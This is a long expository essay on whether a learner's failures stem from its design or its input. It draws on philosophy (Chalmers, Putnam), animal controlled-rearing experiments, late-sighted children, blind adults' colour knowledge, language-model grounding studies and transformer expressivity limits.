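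Suppose the senses report only whether the day is longer than the night, so that $g(a,b) = a$. This merges spring with summer and autumn with winter. A learner can answer every question about *a* correctly. For questions about *b*, the best it can do is to choose the more probable answer for each input, which gives an accuracy of

$$\sum_x \max_b P(x, b).$$

If the seasons are equally common, this comes to ¼ + ¼ = ½, which is no better than guessing. More data and a larger network would not help. *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (Achille and Soatto, 2022) calls two concepts *indistinguishable* if they would produce exactly the same set of possible observations. Even unlimited observations could not separate such concepts.

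A learner can still look competent. Suppose spring and autumn each make up 40% of the examples, and summer and winter 10% each. The formula then gives 80% accuracy, which the learner reaches by assuming the days are getting longer whenever they are longer than the nights, and getting shorter otherwise. Someone who tested it only in summer would find it wrong every time and might conclude it had the idea backwards.

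So far the learner has received reports in no particular order. Now suppose it receives one per season, in sequence: 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. A season of long days must be spring if the previous season had short days, and summer if it had long days. Two reports in a row are enough to identify all four seasons, even though $g$ still drops *b* every time. But the learner has to remember the previous report. A network with no access to earlier inputs would still be right only half the time, this time because of its design.

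A learner that can act may recover still more. A house and a piece of stage scenery can look identical from the front, but anyone who walks around them can see the difference. Achille and Soatto argue that control over what to observe is essential for understanding physical objects, and that it helps vision more than hearing. A person with a missing sense can usually still move about and ask questions, unlike a network trained on a fixed set of examples.

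### Text, and thought without senses

Text-only training mainly impoverishes the input. It also relabels it, but that is probably the smaller problem. The word "north" doesn't resemble the direction, but how people use words can still reveal how the things they name are related. The blog post *Can a text-only model ever understand things the way we see?* describes a network that receives one compass direction and has to produce either of its neighbours, so "north" is followed by "east" or "west" equally often. According to the post, even a two-layer network learns to represent the four words as a ring in the right order.

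The training objective alone doesn't guarantee this. North and south have the same neighbours, so a network could give perfect answers while representing them identically. Whether it represents them differently depends on how it learns. The data also can't determine which word stands for the real north, because every training pair would still be correct if the ring were rotated or flipped.

The impoverishment is more serious, because text leaves out nearly everything a camera would record. In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) points out that 30 seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while *War and Peace* takes up about 3. But he thinks leaving out so much detail is an advantage. He argues that only AI systems trained extensively on language reason well across many subjects, and that they can because language keeps the facts people care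 about and drops the rest. In the same way, a learner that only ever had to answer questions about *a* would lose nothing if its senses dropped *b*. However, writers also leave out what they expect every reader to know from experience, and a reader without that experience may need the missing information.

Text doesn't have to be impoverished. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) notes that the data in an image file can be written out as text. He expects that a powerful language model given all its pictures this way would answer questions roughly as well as a model of similar design and size given the images directly. This is a prediction, not an experimental result. If he is right, text is impoverished because of what people write down, not because of the medium.

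Leading models now learn from pictures and recordings as well as text, but a text-only learner is still a good test of whether understanding requires senses. Chalmers argues that it doesn't. He rejects the claim that a being can think only if it has at some time been able to sense. He imagines a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described a similar case, a floating man who comes into existence in mid-air with his sight blocked and his limbs apart, and who would still affirm that he exists. Unlike a pure thinker, the floating man has senses, though he isn't using them.

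It seems conceivable that a pure thinker could do only arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers takes this as a good reason to think it possible unless something rules it out. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that every concept is partly made up of sensory representations, and others hold that thoughts get their content from the thinker's surroundings. Chalmers replies that both ideas are plausible for concepts such as red and water, but much less so for a concept such as two.

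In his view, a pure thinker could think about itself, logic and causes, and could guess at laws relating unknown quantities. It could not fully grasp red, loud or painful, and it could understand space only as a mathematical structure. It also could not think about Barack Obama in particular. If it could read and write, sentences about Obama would connect it to him through the people who wrote them, much as newspaper articles connect him to readers who know him only from the news. Its grasp of red would still be incomplete, like that of Mary, a colour scientist in a thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never left a black-and-white room.

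If this is right, a missing sense leaves gaps in particular concepts but does not prevent understanding in general. Similarly, nobody can picture a four-dimensional sphere, but mathematicians can calculate its volume, as the post about text-only models observes. Few people would deny that those mathematicians understand what they are calculating.

The argument depends heavily on what we can conceive, which is weak evidence about any actual system. Chalmers says he is only removing one objection to the idea that language models can think, not arguing that they do. He also concedes that a human born without any working senses, including the bodily ones, would very likely never develop the ability to think. If so, the argument's first step is true only of brains that receive some reasonable input.

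### The brain in a vat

The most famous case of staged input is the brain in a vat. A computer feeds a brain the signals a body would normally send it, and adjusts them whenever the brain tries to act. The brain seems to be wrong about almost everything, since it believes it has legs and is walking in the sun. This fits the prediction, in the second step of the argument, that distorted input will produce wrong concepts.

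In 1981 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a brain that had always been in a vat, with a computer producing its experiences, would be less wrong about the world than it might seem. He held that a word can refer to something only if the speaker has a suitable causal connection to it. The brain has never had contact with trees, but its word "tree" is connected to the computer processes that produce its experiences of trees. The word therefore refers to something like those processes, and the brain's belief that there is a tree in front of it may be true. By the same reasoning, its word "vat" does not refer to the real vat that contains it, so if it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is false. Putnam concluded that we can rule out having always been brains in vats.

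Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, agrees that the brain's beliefs may be mostly true but rejects Putnam's argument for this. Causal connections aren't enough for reference, because the word "phlogiston" had many causal connections but referred to nothing. Chemists once thought phlogiston was a substance that burning things gave off. He also thinks Putnam's argument depends on particular words. Even if the brain can't truly think that it is a brain in a vat, it could truly think that its mind receives its inputs from a computer simulation.

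Chalmers argues that we would still have hands and sit at tables if we discovered that the smallest physical processes consist of computations, that beings outside space and time created the universe, and that our minds lie outside physical space but interact with it. In his view, a person who has lived in a simulation all their life is in just this situation, with the added detail that the creators designed the computations as a simulation. It follows that such a person also has hands and sits at tables, though the tables ultimately consist of computation.

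One could object that a simulated table is not a table. Chalmers replies that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could also underlie real physics, whatever its makers intended, though it must also be connected to someone's experiences in the right way. Hanley (2016) uses the meaning of words for kinds of thing to argue that Chalmers's view does not defeat scepticism, even if it is attractive in other ways.

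Even if Chalmers is right, it matters how the person came to be deceived. If a scientist connected someone to a simulation yesterday, that person is wrong about where they are, because their words got their meanings outside the simulation. Truman, who grows up among actors on a television set in *The Truman Show* without knowing it, is right about the chairs in front of him but wrong about most of what lies beyond the set. The worst case is someone whose experiences have no cause and are orderly only by an enormous coincidence, because almost all of their beliefs about the outside world would be false.

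Staged input doesn't always lead to wrong concepts. A network trained only on records of chess games played with altered rules might learn those rules perfectly and still fail a test on ordinary chess. It would fail because the two games differ, not because the network is defective. Most training text is different from these records because people in our world wrote it about our world, so a model that learns a false claim about Paris from it is wrong about Paris. The simulation in the thought experiment also responds to what the brain does, while a fixed collection of text does not respond to the model.

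### How far the comparison goes

The comparison does succeed in showing that a failure need not count against a design. Bayes' rule gives the conditions for this. Let F be the failure, and let B and G be the hypotheses that the design is bad or good. Then

$$\frac{P(B \mid F)}{P(G \mid F)} = \frac{P(F \mid B)}{P(F \mid G)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(G)}.$$

If the input is so poor that even a good design would certainly fail, failure is no evidence of a bad design. For example, a learner can't reliably report whether the days are getting longer if its input never contains the answer. But if the input does contain the answer, a good design is more likely to find it than a bad one, so failure is some evidence against the design. Anyone who blames the data for a failure therefore has to show that the data lacked something the task required.

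It is much harder to conclude from this comparison that the network's design is adequate. A pocket calculator given distorted input would also fail to understand the world, and by the same argument we could blame the input rather than the calculator's design. We are confident that the human brain's design is adequate because billions of people who grew up with ordinary input understand things. To get similar evidence about a network's design, we would have to train a network with that design on better data and find that it succeeds.

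Better data can't overcome every limit of an architecture. Achille and Soatto show that standard feed-forward networks, which pass their input once through a fixed series of layers, cannot capture the concept of an even number, whatever their size and however much data they receive. Such a network can only divide its inputs into finitely many regions, but odd and even numbers alternate forever.

The comparison also confuses the capacity to understand with actual understanding. A newborn has the capacity to understand Portuguese but doesn't yet understand any of it. Achille and Soatto use a definition in which a learner understands a concept when, after finitely many examples, its guesses settle permanently on a program that captures the concept correctly. An architecture might be able to represent such a program even if training never finds it. For example, they think transformers could in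 principle represent any computable concept but cannot learn all of them with current methods. The person raised on distorted input has at best the capacity to understand. If a network is in the same position, its defenders have admitted that it does not yet understand, and have argued only that its architecture might allow it to after different training.

Someone who grew up with distorted senses may lack even the capacity to understand, because a brain develops physically in response to its input and might no longer be normal. Engineers can reset a network's weights to random numbers and train the same design again on better data, but nobody can do this with a person. Researchers can investigate how much capacity remains through experiments on animals reared with altered senses and studies of people, including studies of what blind people know about colour.

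## What happened to animals and people whose senses were altered

To learn what distorted input does to a normal brain, researchers need to compare brains that started out alike but received different input. They do this through *controlled rearing*, raising animals from birth or hatching in environments where they control the sensory input. Animals of the same species begin life with much the same brain, so if two groups raised in different environments turn out differently, the input caused the difference. If they turn out alike, something else determined the result. Researchers may not do this to children, but they can study people who were born blind and gained sight years later through surgery, and people who have been blind all their lives but hear others talk about what things look like.

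### Stripes, coloured light and rerouted nerves

In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported on kittens raised in the dark except for a few hours a day, which each kitten spent in a tall cylinder painted with either vertical or horizontal stripes. A wide collar kept it from seeing its own body. In an ordinary cat's visual cortex, different cells respond to edges at different angles, and every angle has plenty of cells. Blakemore and Cooper found that their cats had cells for the angle they had grown up with and practically none for the perpendicular angle. The cats also seemed blind to edges at that perpendicular angle. One reared among vertical stripes would follow a rod held upright but ignore it when it was horizontal.

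Later work weakened this famous result. Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk repeated the experiment in 1975, with stricter precautions against bias in how they chose and measured cells, and did not find the effect. One possible reason is that a kitten in a cylinder can tilt its head, which changes the angle of the stripes on its retina. In 1978 Stryker and other colleagues reared kittens in goggles with lines inside, which move with the head, and did find a bias towards the experienced angle. Frank Sengpiel and colleagues used optical imaging in 1999 to map a whole patch of cortex at once. Their stripe-reared cats had cells for every angle, but up to twice as much of the cortex responded to the experienced angle as to the perpendicular one.

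Yoichi Sugita (2004) raised infant monkeys for nearly a year in a room lit by only one narrow band of wavelengths at a time. Surfaces in such light differ in brightness but not in colour. After long training the monkeys could match colours, which means their eyes could still distinguish wavelengths. But they judged which colours were similar very differently from ordinary monkeys, and they had lost most of their *colour constancy*, the ability to see a banana as yellow both at noon and under a lamp.

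Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the brain that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex then received signals from the eye, and its cells came to respond best to edges at particular angles, arranged in a map like the one in visual cortex but less orderly. In a later experiment, the team rewired only one side of the brain and taught the ferrets to respond in one way to lights and in another to sounds. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights. The auditory cortex evidently has no fixed design that limits it to sound, though the less orderly map suggests that it isn't fully interchangeable with visual cortex. The two areas also share much of their basic circuitry, so the experiment provides little evidence about brains or networks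 with very different designs.

### Chicks and an object that jumps while hidden

Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, tested for object permanence, the expectation that an object still exists when it is out of sight. This is closer to a belief than a preference for vertical edges is. Jean Piaget thought that human infants acquire object permanence at eight or nine months, because younger ones don't search for hidden things. Later researchers used easier reaching tasks and measured how long infants look, and found signs of it in the first few months. But even a young infant has seen many things disappear behind others and come back, so these studies can't show whether the infant learned it.

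Chicks are better subjects for this. They can walk on their first day, and they *imprint*, which means they treat the first object they get to know as a companion and try to stay near it. Wood and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness, carried them to their chambers using night-vision goggles, and kept each one alone between two monitors that showed a virtual room. The only object a chick saw was a virtual one on the monitors. The food was grain, because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape as an object does, and the troughs were transparent so that they couldn't hide anything.

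In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with an object that moved around an otherwise empty room, so they never saw anything go behind anything else. In the tests that followed, two screens rose from the virtual floor, and the object moved behind one of them and stayed there for two minutes. In a harder version, one screen slid to the middle, covered the object, and slid back with the object still behind it. A camera recorded where the chick stood. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the easier version, and seven of the eight did so in the harder one, but this preference faded during the second minute. Since the chicks had never seen an object hidden before the tests, they could not have learned from such events that hidden objects persist.

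The second experiment used another eight chicks and gave half of them staged input, in which the world follows false rules. For the four chicks with normal input, an object that went behind a screen always reappeared from behind the same screen. For the four with staged input, it always reappeared from behind the opposite screen, as though it had teleported. Each chick saw thousands of these events over four days. Both rules held every time, so if chicks simply learned the regularities of their world, the staged group should have waited by the opposite screen. Instead, all eight chicks stood by the screen where the object had disappeared, and the two groups behaved almost identically.

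This result is a problem for the comparison with a person raised on distorted input, which assumes that false input from birth produces wrong concepts. The chicks still expected hidden objects to persist, which is correct in our world, although everything they had seen of hidden objects contradicted it. But the expectation was wrong in the world they lived in, where a learner without it would have found the object every time. Wood and colleagues describe object permanence as an inductive bias of the newborn brain because it goes beyond the animal's experience and limits what the animal can learn.

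Each world had only four chicks, but each chick in the second experiment completed an average of 1,661 test trials, so we can be fairly sure what these particular animals did. Why they did it is less certain, because chicks may not be good at learning arbitrary sequences. In a preregistered study, Wood (2019) found that none of the chicks learned which shape tended to follow which, although they did remember the individual shapes. If so, the teleporting object may have had little effect because the chicks could hardly learn any rule of that kind, not because they were committed to object permanence. A useful control would be an equally arbitrary rule that doesn't conflict with object permanence. If chicks learned that rule but not the teleporting one, the case for a specific bias would be much stronger.

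A LessWrong post, *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, accepts the findings but suggests that learning may have nothing to do with them. Part of the brainstem turns an animal's eyes and body towards whatever deserves attention. It may keep a rough map of the surroundings, mark each place where there is probably something to approach, and move the marks along with the motion the animal sees. This routine would send the chick to the screen where the object vanished. It would also solve the harder task, because the mark would travel with the sliding screen. The teleporting world could not retrain the routine, which would never move a mark across a gap. The post is quick and poorly researched by its own description, and it has no direct evidence for the map in chicks. If it is right, the learning parts of a chick's brain could even have picked up the false rule while an inborn routine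 controlled where the chick walked.

Wood and colleagues don't claim that experience is irrelevant. Chicks reared with an object that moves in visible jumps develop a weaker expectation of permanence, and only the hidden jumps had no effect. Missing other kinds of experience also has lasting effects. Across the three experiments in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with a single virtual object recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of them.

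An ability present at hatching may still have been learned. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity pass across its retina. Each wave is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. Developing brains also strengthen connections between cells that fire in close succession. Wood and colleagues suggest that the waves may act as training data and that the early brain may then become less changeable, which would protect what it had learned. They did not test this in the chicks, but they recommend a "prenatal" training phase for artificial systems. If they are right, architecture and data are harder to separate, because an animal's genes would specify a brain that produces its own first dataset. The nearest equivalent in engineering would be a network that comes with a program for generating synthetic training examples.

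### Networks given a chick's view

The same laboratory has also asked whether artificial networks can learn from what a chick sees. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier experiment with 35 chicks. Each chick spent its first week with one virtual object that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chicks had to tell that object from an unfamiliar one, mostly from angles they had never seen, and they did well. Researchers often cite results like this as evidence that brains need far less data than networks do.

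Pandey and colleagues built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. For each of the four conditions in which chicks had grown up, they recorded 10,000 pictures from the viewpoint of a virtual animal wandering around the chamber. Even a chick raised with one object gets varied data, because it sees many different views of the object as it moves around. They then used five methods to train convolutional networks on these pictures, starting from random weights and without labels. To test a network, they froze its weights and trained a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart from the network's internal activity. The networks scored between 68.5% and 82.6% on views that the classifier had not been trained on, where guessing would give 50%.

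They also ran the test on networks that had received no training at all. These are the scores for the smallest and largest networks, before and after training with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture:

| Network | Random weights | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

Most of the large network's performance came from its design and was present before training. The convolutional design alone apparently preserves enough about an object to help a classifier recognise it from a new angle. This weakens the premise that a network with random weights understands nothing, or at least the assumption that its internal activity is useless. The small network started out much worse but ended up better. Pandey and colleagues conclude that built-in structure and learning can partly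 replace each other. To check that the larger networks hadn't just run short of data, they tried training sets of 5,000 to 80,000 pictures, and the smaller networks still gained more.

The chicks' and networks' scores are only loosely comparable. The researchers trained the classifier on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges, and no chick had such help. When they trained it on only one range, its scores fell but stayed well above chance. The chicks also had to decide where to go, while the networks only processed pictures.

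*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes a closer match, in which artificial agents moved around the virtual chamber themselves and learned by reinforcement. The agents developed a rudimentary form of imprinting and some ability to recognise objects, but a large gap remained between them and the chicks. Most of the chicks came to recognise objects in much the same way, while the agents developed a wide variety of behaviours despite sharing an architecture. These agents do not fit Betker's claim that networks trained on the same data end up alike. The result also shows that a brain's design and a network's architecture are not exactly comparable, because chicks probably share much of their initial wiring, while two networks with the same layers usually begin with different random weights.

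The convolutional networks had a built-in assumption about pictures, so Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, used transformers, which have far fewer built-in assumptions. They combined four shapes with four colours to make 16 test objects, and checked which ones a network represented as similar. Untrained transformers grouped the objects by colour. The researchers then trained the transformers to give similar representations to video frames that occur close together in time. After training on pictures from a simulated chick chamber containing a single object, the networks grouped new objects by shape, as chicks do. This preference for shape did not develop when the researchers limited where the virtual animal could look or move. When the training video came from cameras on people's heads, the three larger transformers learned to use shape, but the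 smallest did so only partially.

Some of this may come from how the researchers prepared the pictures. During training they randomly altered the colours in 80% of the images and turned 20% grey, a common practice. A network can't rely on colour to match frames if the colours keep changing, so the alterations push it towards using shape. Pandey and colleagues examined this effect and report that a simulated retina, with a realistic arrangement of light-sensitive cells, can replace the alterations. If so, a realistic eye would do some of the same work, but the transformers would still have needed more than raw pictures and a general learning rule to learn shape.

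The laboratory's work thus makes a case both for a persistent inborn expectation and for networks that start out nearly blank. The two are compatible only if much of the learning happens before hatching or comes from the animal's body. Wood (2026) supports the second explanation in a conference abstract, arguing that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when a flexible, general-purpose network has a specialised body. The chick study suggests a direct test in which researchers would train a network on simulated retinal waves, put it in the teleporting world, and see which screen it waits by.

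### Children who gained sight late

In 1688 the Irish philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke whether someone born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which just by looking if they gained sight. Project Prakash, which Pawan Sinha of MIT launched in 2005, has made it possible to check. It finds children in India who were born with treatable blindness, usually because of cataracts, and arranges surgery for them. In *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"*, Sinha, Chatterjee and colleagues (2013) report that newly sighted children could not recognise by sight an object they had just felt, but could do so after as little as a week.

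The children therefore seem not to have been born with a link between sight and touch, but they learned one very quickly. Some visual processing needs even less experience. According to the literature review in *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, newly sighted children fall for certain visual illusions immediately after surgery, although many researchers had expected the illusions to require visual experience.

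*Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2024) is the study that comes closest to an experiment on training data. The researchers worked with 10 children who had gained sight late, and tested them several months or years after their operations on recognising objects in colour pictures and in greyscale versions. Removing the colour markedly reduced these children's scores but made no difference to the scores of sighted children of the same age.

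Vogelsang and colleagues suggest that the order of experience explains this. A newborn's cones, the cells needed for colour vision, are immature, so a baby ordinarily first learns to recognise things mainly from light and dark. A child whose cataracts are removed at age ten already has mature cones, so they see colour well from the start and may come to rely on it too much.

MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color* describes how researchers tested the idea on AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. They trained one version on grey pictures and then colour ones, to resemble an ordinary baby's experience, and another only on colour pictures, to resemble that of a child after surgery. The first version recognised objects well in both kinds of picture. The second did well on colour pictures but poorly on grey ones and those with altered hues.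 To check whether it simply needed examples of grey pictures, the researchers trained a third version on colour first and grey afterwards. It still did worse on grey pictures than the version that had started with them. Networks that began with grey pictures relied on brightness and hardly changed their method when trained on colour. Those that began with colour did change when trained on grey pictures, but not enough.

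So networks with the same architecture, trained on the same two kinds of picture, learned different things because the pictures came in a different order. Neither a description of the architecture nor a list of the training data would reveal this.

The evidence from the children is less secure. Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, reanalysed the same data and came to the opposite conclusion. Their objection concerns the scale on which to measure a loss. Many of the sighted children scored close to 100%, where there is little room for colour to help. Wallis and Martin therefore used log-odds. For a proportion of correct answers $p$, this is

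$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose losing colour lowers one child's score from 95% to 90% and a second child's from 75% to 60%. In percentage points, the second child's drop is three times as large, 15 points against 5. On the log-odds scale, the two drops are about the same size, 0.75 and 0.69, because each roughly doubles the odds of a mistake.

Wallis and Martin compared a statistical model in which colour helped the late-sighted children more with a simpler one in which it helped both groups equally. The data were about 3 to 33 times more probable under the simpler model, depending on what the researchers assumed beforehand about the likely size of any difference. The corresponding *Bayes factor* (the probability of the data under the more complicated model divided by their probability under the simpler one) was between 0.030 and 0.321.

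That is evidence against the original claim, but their plausible values for the group difference run from about −0.65 to 0.49 in log-odds, so colour could still improve one group's odds more than one and a half times as much as the other's. With ten late-sighted children, neither analysis can exclude a moderate effect. Sinha and Lukas Vogelsang, who both worked on the original study, shared the data and commented on an early version of the reanalysis. Wallis and Martin say that the conclusion depends on which statistical model one thinks is more appropriate. Log-odds seem to me the better choice for scores this close to the maximum, but it would help more to give the sighted children harder pictures, so that both groups got the same score in colour. The choice of scale would then matter much less.

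The network results don't depend on the children's scores, and the MIT group has extended them. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) trained a modified AlexNet on blurred grey pictures for 100 passes through the data, then on sharp colour pictures for another 100. A comparison network received sharp colour pictures for all 200. The researchers then showed both networks pictures with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with an elephant's skin. The network that had started with blurred pictures was much more likely to classify these pictures by outline, as people do. It lost this preference entirely when the researchers removed the first-layer filters least sensitive to colour, which made up fewer than a quarter of that layer. The result held for five sets of random starting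 weights and several variations in the training.

Poor early input does not help with everything. In *Gestalt processing in late-sighted children and deep neural networks* (2025), the same group studied *perceptual grouping*, which makes a grid of dots look like rows when the dots in each row match. Ten late-sighted children showed no clear improvement in the month after surgery, and five retested about four months after surgery still did poorly. Normally developing infants can group by brightness at about three months of age. The networks also did badly. Early training on blurred images raised the share of AlexNet's correct decisions that depended on shape from 46% to 66%, but its effect on grouping was very small.

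Some social uses of sight also seem slow to develop. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* compares 23 children treated for cataracts with 57 other children. The other children were quicker to touch a balloon on a screen if a man pictured there had just looked towards it, even when the researchers blurred the pictures to match the treated children's vision. The man's gaze did not make the treated children quicker, although they could see his eyes.

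These children are therefore only partly like the person in the argument about distorted input. Their blindness came from a lack of normal visual input, not from a fault in their brains. But some of their difficulties persist after the input improves, which suggests that the brain has changed or has failed to develop in the usual way. Their sight after surgery is also often less sharp than normal, and years of blindness affect schooling and much else. A child who learns to match sight with touch in a week still has the capacity to do so, but one who can't group dots after four months may have lost the capacity for grouping, or may just need longer.

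### What people born blind know about colour

Locke wrote of a studious blind man who announced that he finally understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet. The story supports the view that a blind person can repeat facts about colour but can't understand them.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and their colleagues asked 20 adults blind from birth and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed on everything except colour.

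The blind participants' mistakes suggested that they had worked out much of what they knew from the kind of animal and where it lives. For example, someone who knows that bats are flying mammals can guess that they have fur and are shaped more like birds. If the blind participants had instead been remembering what others told them, they should have known most about the features that sighted people find easiest to describe. But colour was the easiest to describe, and the blind and sighted groups disagreed about it most.

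*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021) compared what blind and sighted people understand about colour. Blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way as sighted participants. Both groups expected two bananas to be the same colour, and also two stop signs, because a stop sign's colour serves a purpose. They thought two cars were less likely to match. They also made similar inferences about unfamiliar objects and gave similar explanations.

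Locke expected blind people to know the facts about colour without understanding them. These participants showed nearly the opposite pattern. They were weaker on the facts but had a good grasp of why things have the colours they do, which is part of the inferential meaning of colour words. The results don't show that they know what red looks like, and presumably, like Mary in her black-and-white room, they don't. But the results do support Chalmers's view that a missing sense leaves a gap in certain concepts without preventing thought about the same subject.

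Blind people, however, learn from more than text. They can feel a banana's skin and ask questions when they don't understand. They know from touch and hearing what it is to perceive something, which may help them imagine what sight does for others.

### What language models recover from text

Text-only language models lack all of those advantages but have far more words to learn from. In *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, from a 2025 symposium, Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues said such models demonstrate what someone could in principle learn from language. In a 2024 study, Raja Marjieh, Thomas Griffiths and others asked GPT models to judge the similarity of pairs of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations from written descriptions. The models' answers correlated with people's judgments for all six kinds of sensation, and their judgments about colour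 reproduced the colour wheel. Text evidently preserves much of how sensations relate to one another, much as text about compass directions can reveal how those directions are arranged.

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings by several thousand people. The models agreed most with people on features such as how emotional a word is, less on features that involve the senses, and least on features that involve moving the body. Missing facts probably don't fully explain the low agreement on movement, because raters had to say how much they themselves experience a thing by acting with a hand or foot, and it is unclear what a correct answer from a language model would be.

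At the same symposium, Anna Ivanova reported that language models easily tell possible events from impossible ones but are less reliable at judging which possible events are likely. They were consistently weaker on physical and spatial matters but had learned a surprising amount about social ones. As Rothschild argued, people put what they care about into language and leave out the rest, and they seldom write down where the cup was in relation to the plate.

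In *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, Lee and Lim (2024) used the well-known H-Test to look for something that text cannot teach about how language looks and sounds. Each of its ten tasks has two groups of phrases that differ in some obvious way, such as whether they rhyme, start with a vowel or contain a hyphen. The model gets up to 50 labelled examples and has to sort new ones without being told the rule. Six text-only models averaged between 44.8% and 60.4%, where guessing would give 50%. More examples made little difference. Larger models from the same family usually did no better, and asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to lower the scores. Lee and Lim compare the models to Mary because a model can describe the letter H correctly and still be wrong about whether it is symmetrical.

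I don't think the test shows that the language models were limited by a lack of senses. Most of its rules concern spelling or punctuation, which are present in text, so a program with no senses could check whether a word is a palindrome. I suspect the models had trouble partly because engineers chose to give them text as tokens, which don't directly show the letters inside them. Rhyme is a better example of something that depends on a sense, since spelling is an unreliable guide to sound. Lee and Lim also note that a model could solve a task like the one about vowels by recalling facts if someone asked it whether the sentence starts with a vowel. The difficulty was therefore in discovering the rule from examples.

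The average scores also hide some evidence that the models had detected a pattern. Cohere's Command model scored only 20.5% on palindromes. With 200 questions and two equally common answers, guessing would almost never produce a score that low. The model must have detected some difference between the two groups but reversed the labels.

GPT-4 scored over 80% on the H-Test in its first run, but Lee and Lim could not reproduce the result a few weeks later. GPT-4o later reached a similar score. OpenAI had trained both models on images as well as text, so Lee and Lim thought that training on images might help, but they also thought that size might be enough and could not explain the improvement. A good score from a current leading model would leave the same doubt about the cause, since these models are also trained on images and recordings. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images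 agreed more closely with people on features related to vision, as we would expect if text had left something out. But commercial models that differ in whether they were trained on images usually differ in other ways.

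## What a network's design makes possible, likely or out of reach

Commercial models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what their designs contribute. A mathematical proof can give stronger evidence if it covers every setting of an architecture's weights, because it then holds regardless of the training data. The case that design matters is strongest where such proofs exist. It is harder to settle when the claim is only that some designs make good representations more likely.

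### What a network can compute

In 1989 the mathematician George Cybenko proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as anyone likes. Researchers call this and similar results *universal approximation theorems*. Let $f$ be a continuous function on a closed, bounded region $K$, such as all pictures whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero, some number of units $N$ and some weights $a_i$, $w_i$ and $b_i$ satisfy

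$$\left|\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x + b_i)\right| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } K,$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that each unit applies to its total input.

Design still matters despite this theorem, because $N$ may have to be enormous and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. The theorem also covers only inputs in $K$, so it doesn't contradict Achille and Soatto's result that standard feed-forward networks can't capture the concept of an even number. Such a network can correctly classify every whole number up to a million as odd or even, but it will fail on some larger numbers. Small changes to the design remove the problem. A unit that computes $\cos(\pi x)$ gives 1 for every even number and −1 for every odd one, and a network that receives the number as a row of digits needs only the last digit.

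For language models, the important limit is how many steps of computation can run in sequence. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the words at the same time. A longer text therefore gets more parallel computation but no more sequential steps.

The standard example is *parity*, the task of saying whether a string such as 1011 contains an even number of 1s. Someone reading from left to right only has to remember "odd" or "even" and switch at each 1. A *recurrent network* can do the same because it takes in one symbol at a time and passes its internal state to the next step, so 500 symbols get 500 steps. A transformer, by contrast, has the same number of layers for 500 symbols as for 5.

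A transformer can still take a shortcut by using attention to average the whole string at once. This gives the share of 1s, $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of 1s and $n$ is the length. But changing a single symbol reverses the right answer while moving this share by only $1/n$. That is 0.025 for 40 symbols and 0.002 for 500, so later layers have to detect smaller differences as strings get longer. The shortcut can be made to work. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) surveys earlier research that constructed both feed-forward networks and transformers that compute parity. A transformer can therefore compute parity, but learning to do so is hard.

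Other tasks have no such shortcut. Suppose someone repeatedly rearranges five cups and announces each move. The cups have only 120 possible orders, so a recurrent network could keep track of the current one. Counting the moves doesn't help, because the same moves in a different sequence can leave the cups in a different order. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a circuit with a fixed number of layers of simple counting gates can compute anything that a transformer with realistic numerical precision computes in one pass. Computer scientists widely believe, but haven't proved, that no such circuit can track the five cups through sequences of every length.

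Writing down intermediate steps lifts this limit. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. For 1011 it can write "odd, odd, even, odd". Each pass then needs only the previous answer and the next symbol, and the number of steps grows with the string. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that, with enough written steps, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, including one that tracks the cups.

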